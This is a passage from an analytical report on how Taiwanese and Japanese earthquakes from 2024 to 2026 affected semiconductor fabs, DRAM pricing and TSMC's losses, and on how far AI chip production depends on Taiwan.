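PSMC (Powerchip) had reported no damage, but two weeks later it apparently expected second-quarter shipments to fall by 5 to 8%. That figure appears only in the headline of TrendForce's *PSMC’s Q1 Loss Narrows, while Q2 Shipments Impacted by Earthquake, Down 5%-8%* (2024), so it's unclear how PSMC arrived at it. The drop equals roughly five to seven days of production, a lot for a company whose fabs were working again within a day or so. PSMC expected its memory lines to stay at 95 to 98% of capacity, which left little room to replace ruined wafers, while its logic lines were at only 65 to 70%. The financial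 effect was probably modest, because PSMC forecast a stable or better gross margin.

UMC (2024) gave no figure for any losses, saying only in its announcement of 3 April that there would be "no meaningful impact" on its finances. Neither that statement nor Vanguard's count of recovered tools is enough to calculate a financial loss.

### Why DRAM makers stopped quoting prices

DRAM makers sell much of their output under contract to large buyers, with whom they regularly renegotiate prices. Smaller lots sell on the spot market at current prices. The earthquake struck on the third day of the second quarter, while sellers and buyers were still settling that quarter's contract prices. Quotations stopped on both markets, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production* (2024), published on 10 April.

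Micron stopped quoting prices for mobile DRAM, the memory used in phones, because it didn't yet know how many wafers it had lost. Samsung also stopped, although it had no DRAM fabs in Taiwan. It may have been waiting to see whether a shortage would let it charge more. Neither company had resumed quoting by 8 April.

SK hynix, the third big memory maker, resumed quoting prices to phone makers on the day of the earthquake and asked for smaller increases than its rivals. TrendForce thought this would hold down prices across the industry. On the spot market, the module makers Kingston and ADATA resumed quoting without raising prices. Buyers had plenty of DDR4 and DDR5, the two newest generations of standard DRAM, and demand was weak. TrendForce saw some room for price increases only in the older DDR3, which was scarce.

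### How much DRAM the earthquake cost

TrendForce estimated on 10 April that the earthquake would reduce the world's second-quarter DRAM output by less than 1%. The next day Micron told US regulators that it could lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's supply, which TrendForce's news service reported as 4 to 6%.

The estimates sound far apart but have different denominators. Micron was talking about its own supply, and it had roughly a fifth of the world market. A loss of 5% at Micron therefore comes to

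5% × 20% = 1%

of world output. The range of 4 to 6% gives 0.8 to 1.2%. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC add only a little, because they are small and their older processes fit fewer bits on each wafer. So the total was probably close to 1%, and TrendForce's "less than 1%" is right only if Micron's loss was in the lower part of the range. Micron's "up to" leaves room for that.

Micron's Taiwanese fabs lost a larger share of their own output than either percentage indicates. They held about 60% of the company's DRAM capacity, according to StorageNewsletter's comment on an announcement by Micron (2024). If the whole 5% loss occurred at these fabs, they lost about 8% of their quarterly output, or seven to eight days of production.

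Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors need, was made outside Taiwan. Micron did not say on 11 April whether the earthquake would affect its HBM, but TrendForce reported that the company made most of it in Hiroshima, Japan. Micron also had only about 5% of the HBM market in 2023. Samsung and SK hynix shared the rest, and Shilov notes that their HBM lines in South Korea were running as usual.

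### Micron's results and the rise in prices

Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) cover March to May, the quarter of the earthquake. The company said it had suffered "some operational disruptions" but had recovered quickly. Its DRAM shipments, measured in bits, fell by a mid-single-digit percentage from the previous quarter.

Micron had used the same phrase in April for its possible loss of supply, but the fall in shipments may have had little to do with the earthquake. Micron ended the quarter with 155 days of inventory across the company, so it could ship chips it had made before the earthquake. It had also planned to sell less to phone makers.

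Micron's DRAM prices rose by about 20% in the same quarter, and most of this rise, too, would probably have happened without the earthquake. On 20 March, two weeks before the earthquake, Micron had forecast revenue of US$6.6 billion, up 13% on the previous quarter (*AI demand and tight supply accelerate return to profitability*, 2024). Its actual revenue was US$6.8 billion. TrendForce described the 3 to 8% increase it expected in mobile DRAM contract prices as seasonal.

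Micron's prices for NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off, also rose by about 20%, even though Micron makes it mainly in Singapore, where the earthquake did no damage. Micron attributed the tight supply of its most advanced memory to demand from AI data centres. HBM made the shortage worse because it needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. The earthquake and the pause in quotations may have helped sellers get slightly higher prices, but there's no sign of a large effect in these figures.

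### TrendForce's rapid estimates in hindsight

| Early estimate | Later report |
|---|---|
| TrendForce, 4 April: foundry and DRAM production "unaffected" | TSMC lost NT$3 billion and Nanya NT$657 million; PSMC forecast a 5–8% fall in shipments |
| TrendForce, 10 April: all DRAM makers fully operational by 8 April | Micron, 11 April: DRAM production not yet fully recovered |
| TrendForce, 10 April: less than 1% of second-quarter DRAM output lost | Micron, 11 April: a possible loss equal to about 1% of world output |

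TrendForce estimated the effect on the whole market well. Within a week it had a figure for DRAM that Micron's own estimate broadly supports, and it correctly predicted that the effect on prices would be limited. But an estimate of the world total can be close even if it misses a large loss at a small maker. If a maker with 2% of the market lost half of its quarterly output, the total would fall by only 1%.

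TrendForce's descriptions of individual companies were less reliable. The word "unaffected" understated even the damage TrendForce already knew of on 4 April. Its claim that every DRAM maker was fully operational by 8 April is also hard to reconcile with Micron's statement three days later. Perhaps TrendForce meant that every fab was running again, while Micron meant that its output was still below normal.

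## The January 2025 earthquake near Tainan, and how far AI chips still depend on Taiwan

The April 2024 earthquake shook three parts of the AI hardware supply chain: the Tainan fabs that make Nvidia's processors, the CoWoS plants that package them, and Micron's memory plants. None of them stopped for long, but it raised the question of how much of the world's chip production a single earthquake could affect.

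### Taiwan's share of world production in 2024

The figures circulating that week differed widely because they measured different things. Taiwan had 46% of the world's foundry capacity in 2023, and 68% of capacity for nodes of 16/14 nm and finer, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Gangjin Damage' TSMC Equipment 70% Recovered*. That is a broad definition of "advanced", since 16 nm and 14 nm chips had been on sale for nearly a decade. Duffy (2024) says in *The Taiwan earthquake is a stark reminder of the risks* that TSMC makes an estimated 90% of the world's "most advanced" chips. Her category is evidently narrower, but she doesn't define it.

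There is no equally exact figure for AI processors. On its earnings call that month, TSMC told investors that almost all the companies innovating in AI were working with it. TSMC used "server AI processors" to mean the chips that train and run AI models in data centres, excluding networking chips and the AI chips in phones. Its first fab in Arizona had only just begun making engineering (trial) wafers, so practically all the AI processors TSMC sold came from Taiwan.

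TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, so the island's share of CoWoS packaging was close to 100%. Memory production was much less concentrated there. A Citi analyst cited by Asia Business Daily put Taiwan's share of DRAM capacity at about 15%, and its share of HBM was even smaller.

### A smaller earthquake, closer to Tainan

At 12:17 a.m. on 21 January 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Dapu township, Chiayi, at a depth of 9.4 km. Its magnitude was 0.8 lower than that of the April 2024 earthquake on the local scale Taiwan's agency uses, which means its waves were about a sixth as high at the same distance. But its epicentre was 35 to 40 km from the Tainan science park, compared with 160 km for the April 2024 earthquake. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives intensities of 5 in Tainan, 4 in Taichung and 3 in Hsinchu. The intensity was therefore one level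 higher in Tainan than in April 2024, and two levels lower in Hsinchu.

TSMC evacuated its sites in the centre and south, whereas in April 2024 it had kept people inside its most advanced Tainan fabs. The intensity was also 5 at UMC's Tainan fab, according to the company's *Response to Recent Taiwan Earthquake* (2025). UMC scrapped some wafers but expected to recover fully in three to four days, with no significant effect on its finances.

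TrendForce again published an assessment on the first day. *Taiwan Earthquake Shows Shows Minimal Impact on Wafer Fabs* (2025) reported no significant damage to the fabs but described debris inside the furnaces as unavoidable. Three days later, TrendForce's news service relayed a more mixed account from the Taiwanese press in *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025). Fab 18 was fully operational by 23 January, but Fab 14, an older complex for mature nodes, had about half of its equipment affected and no clear date for recovery.

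### How many wafers TSMC lost in January 2025

TSMC again said it had scrapped "a certain number" of wafers but gave no count, and press estimates differed by as much as a factor of six. Tom's Hardware cited an estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 from the German site ComputerBase. The newspaper Liberty Times cited supply-chain sources who put the total at about 60,000, with 25,000 to 30,000 wafers damaged at Fab 18 and more than 30,000 unusable at Fab 14. Even 60,000 wafers would be less than two days of TSMC's output, which averaged around 37,000 a day.

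TSMC's accounts support the higher count. The company estimated its loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance. In the first half of 2025 it also wrote down machinery by NT$1.67 billion, at least partly because of the earthquake, according to TSMC's *合併財務報告暨會計師核閱報告* (2026), the Chinese version of its accounts. If all of that write-down belongs to the earthquake, about NT$3.6 billion remains for wafers and materials. At the end of June 2025 TSMC valued its work in process at NT$199 billion. Spread over roughly 3.4 million wafers, about a quarter's production, that is some NT$58,000 each:

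NT$3.6 billion ÷ NT$58,000 ≈ 62,000 wafers

This calculation is as rough as the one for April 2024, which gave about 30,000. But even half of 62,000 is well above 20,000, so the ComputerBase figure was probably too low.

### The two losses compared

On 10 February TSMC (2025) warned that revenue for the quarter would be near the lower end of its forecast of US$25 billion to US$25.8 billion. It kept its margin forecasts and its outlook for the year. In April TSMC (2025) reported revenue of US$25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of the range. The gross margin was 58.8%, near the top of the forecast. Either TSMC made up the lost production faster than it had expected, or other sales offset the loss.

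| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, Taiwan's agency | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Distance from epicentre to Tainan fabs | 160 km | 35–40 km |
| Intensity in Tainan | 4 | 5 |
| Intensity in Hsinchu | up to 5 | 3 |
| TSMC's initial loss, after insurance | NT$3.0 billion | NT$5.3 billion |
| Share of the quarter's revenue | 0.45% | 0.63% |
| Equivalent in sales | 10 hours | 14 hours |

TSMC's January loss was 77% larger than its April 2024 loss, but only about 40% larger relative to revenue, because the company had grown. The January earthquake was much smaller but did more financial damage, most likely because it was closer to the most valuable fabs.

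Two events are too few to show how fast losses rise with shaking. The earthquakes struck different mixes of fabs, and the wafers in them had different values. The NT$5.3 billion also covers more than one shock, because TSMC attributed the scrap to both the 21 January earthquake and several strong aftershocks during the Lunar New Year holiday.

Insurance further weakens the comparison. TSMC settled its April 2024 claims only in the second quarter of 2026, and ended up with a net gain of about NT$4.3 billion from the earthquake, according to a note in its accounts (TSMC, 2026). This was NT$7.3 billion better than the first estimate. TSMC did not explain how a loss became a gain. One possibility is that it books ruined wafers at the cost of making them, while the insurers paid closer to the selling price, which is more than twice as high. The insurers may also have paid for new machines to replace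 old ones that had lost most of their book value. TSMC has not reported a final settlement for January 2025, so the NT$5.3 billion loss may shrink too.

### Yilan in December 2025

The next earthquake to stop fabs in Taiwan struck off Yilan, in the north-east, at 11:05 p.m. on 27 December 2025. Taiwan's weather agency put the magnitude at 7.0 and the USGS put it at 6.6, according to Thairath's *Magnitude 6.6 Earthquake Shakes Taiwan Taipei Trembles, TSMC Evacuates Factories* (2025). The earthquake's depth of about 70 km weakened the shaking at the surface. Lee and Wu (2025) reported in *Taiwan Rattled by 7.0 Magnitude Quake, Weather Agency Says* that all power plants kept working.

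The intensity was 4 in Hsinchu, where TSMC evacuated a few fabs, but only 2 to 3 at its advanced fabs in the south. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) cites press reports that quartz tubes broke and wafers were damaged at some of TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu and central Taiwan, and that production was close to normal by 29 December. An unnamed memory fab in Taoyuan was affected more and needed at least three to five days to recover.

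Liberty Times reported that losses across the industry could reach tens of billions of NT dollars. It also said the damage was less severe than in April 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless it was counting losses before insurance. DIGITIMES's *News tagged earthquake* describes TSMC's losses as minor.

Where the shaking occurred mattered more than it would have a few years earlier. TSMC makes its newest chips, at 2 nm, in Kaohsiung in the south and at Fab 20 in Baoshan, near Hsinchu in the north. Using two sites makes one earthquake less likely to stop all 2 nm production, but an earthquake in the north can now interrupt part of it.

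### Kumamoto in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake about 10 km deep struck Kumamoto, in south-western Japan, and shook one of TSMC's overseas fabs. Chen (2026), in *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*, reported a maximum intensity of 7 on the Japanese scale, which resembles Taiwan's, and 5+ at the fab in Kikuyo.

TSMC evacuated its Kumamoto fab and found no damage, according to *M7.1 Japan*, an alert from Verisk, which models disaster losses. TrendForce reported that the fab was still idle for equipment inspections on 3 August. On 4 August, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported that it had fully returned to normal. A fab can lose about a week of production to inspections even when it isn't damaged.

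Other chipmakers had more to repair. Renesas, which makes chips for cars, found fallen ceiling panels, cracked walls and water leaks. It restarted one plant on 29 July and planned to restart another on 5 August. Sony, whose Kumamoto plant is the world's largest for image sensors, planned to restart in stages from 4 August and return to normal output by mid-August, according to Automotive Logistics. Jiji Press' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations* (2026) forecast that chip production in the prefecture would return to its earlier level by the end of August.

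The effect on AI was small. TSMC's Kumamoto fab accounts for less than 3% of the company's capacity and makes chips at 12 nm and above.

### What a stronger earthquake near the fabs could cost

Strong earthquakes have struck much closer to the present sites of the science parks. In 1935 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake killed more than 3,200 people between Hsinchu and Taichung. In 1946 an earthquake of about magnitude 6 ruptured the Hsinhua fault within about 10 km of where the Tainan park now stands.

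At the end of June 2026, TSMC valued its machinery at NT$2,265 billion and its work in process at NT$284 billion. Both figures include its plants abroad. The January 2025 earthquake destroyed no more than about 0.1% of the machinery by value.

Suppose that a nearer earthquake destroyed 5% of the machinery and a fifth of the work in process. That would cost

5% × 2,265 + 20% × 284 ≈ NT$170 billion

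before insurance, or 32 times the January 2025 loss. These percentages are only an illustration, not a forecast. The calculation also uses book values, and new machines would cost more than the depreciated ones they replaced.

Lost sales could soon exceed the cost of the physical damage. In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC sold about NT$14 billion of chips and services a day, so a complete stop would cost it NT$170 billion in sales in about 12 days. UMC needed about ten days to recover from the 1999 earthquake and the long blackout that came with it. Replacing broken EUV scanners would take far longer, because only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and it builds fewer than a hundred a year.

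### A warning, or proof of resilience?

On the day of the April 2024 earthquake, David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Duffy that the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan was "an existential threat". Bader argued that a halt in production would be devastating because cars, phones and weapons all need chips. Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, was milder, telling investors that the earthquake was a reminder of the risk in having so much foundry production in one region.

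TSMC's chief executive, Wei, drew the opposite lesson, telling investors that the quick recovery from Taiwan's largest earthquake in 25 years showed "the resilience of our operation in Taiwan".

The losses support Wei's claim for shaking as strong as the fabs experienced. An initial loss of less than half a percent of one quarter's revenue, which later became a gain, is not a disaster for TSMC. The January 2025 earthquake strengthens the case, because it shook Tainan harder and Fab 18 was working again after about two days.

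But Wei's comparison with the past 25 years is about magnitude, and the largest earthquake in that period reached the Tainan fabs at an intensity of only 4, so it is weak evidence about what a strong earthquake nearby would do. The losses don't refute Bader either, because he warned about a halt in production, and neither earthquake caused one longer than a few days. The sharpest disagreement is over how likely a long halt is, and two short ones can't settle that. Bader also called Taiwan a geopolitical hot zone and wanted a major fab somewhere else.

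### AI chips made outside Taiwan by late 2026

TSMC's quarterly sales have nearly doubled since the April 2024 earthquake, from US$20.8 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to US$40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026). Nodes of 7 nm and finer brought in 77% of its wafer revenue, up from 65% in early 2024. A day's stoppage in Taiwan would therefore interrupt about twice as much business as in 2024, and a larger share of it would be in advanced chips.

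The main alternative to Taiwan is Arizona, where TSMC makes 4 nm chips. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. The fab is now a sizeable business. In the first half of 2026, TSMC bought NT$84 billion of output from its Arizona subsidiary, equal to about 3.5% of the group's revenue, and the subsidiary made a profit of NT$36 billion.

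Arizona's share of AI processors is harder to work out, because the fab also makes other chips and TSMC doesn't publish the split. In 2024 TSMC expected server AI processors to exceed 20% of its revenue by 2028. If they had already reached 20% and the Arizona fab had made only those processors, Arizona would have supplied about a sixth of them. The real share is almost certainly lower.

Processors made in Arizona may still have to be packaged in Taiwan. When Nvidia presented its wafer, the chips had to go there for CoWoS packaging. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor have both planned advanced packaging in Arizona, but Amkor did not expect to start production before 2028. Until such plants are running, an earthquake that stopped packaging in Taiwan could also delay processors from Arizona.

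Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still comes from South Korea, but Korean memory has also come to depend partly on TSMC. SK hynix chose TSMC to make HBM4's base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each memory stack.

Nobody publishes an exact share of AI chips that need at least one production step in Taiwan. For processors that TSMC makes, the share was still close to 100% as long as the chips made in Arizona went back to Taiwan for packaging. The exceptions are processors from other foundries, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, which SMIC makes in China.

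TSMC plans to expand further outside Taiwan. In July 2026 it added US$100 billion to its existing US$165 billion investment plan for the United States but gave no timetable for the extra money, according to KGI's broker report *一百分的財報，但市場期待更多* (2026).

Companies have said little about earthquakes when explaining why they build abroad. Two weeks after the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC cited its American customers' growth, their trust and its own future expansion as reasons for its overseas fabs. Duffy expected the earthquake to add to the pressure to diversify, but she said US officials were worried about trade tensions and Chinese military aggression. UMC came closest to citing earthquakes in January 2025, when it reassured customers that having fabs in several regions would help it deliver on time. The statement was not a plan to move. TSMC chose Kumamoto for its first fab in Japan only a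 few years after two major earthquakes struck there in April 2016.
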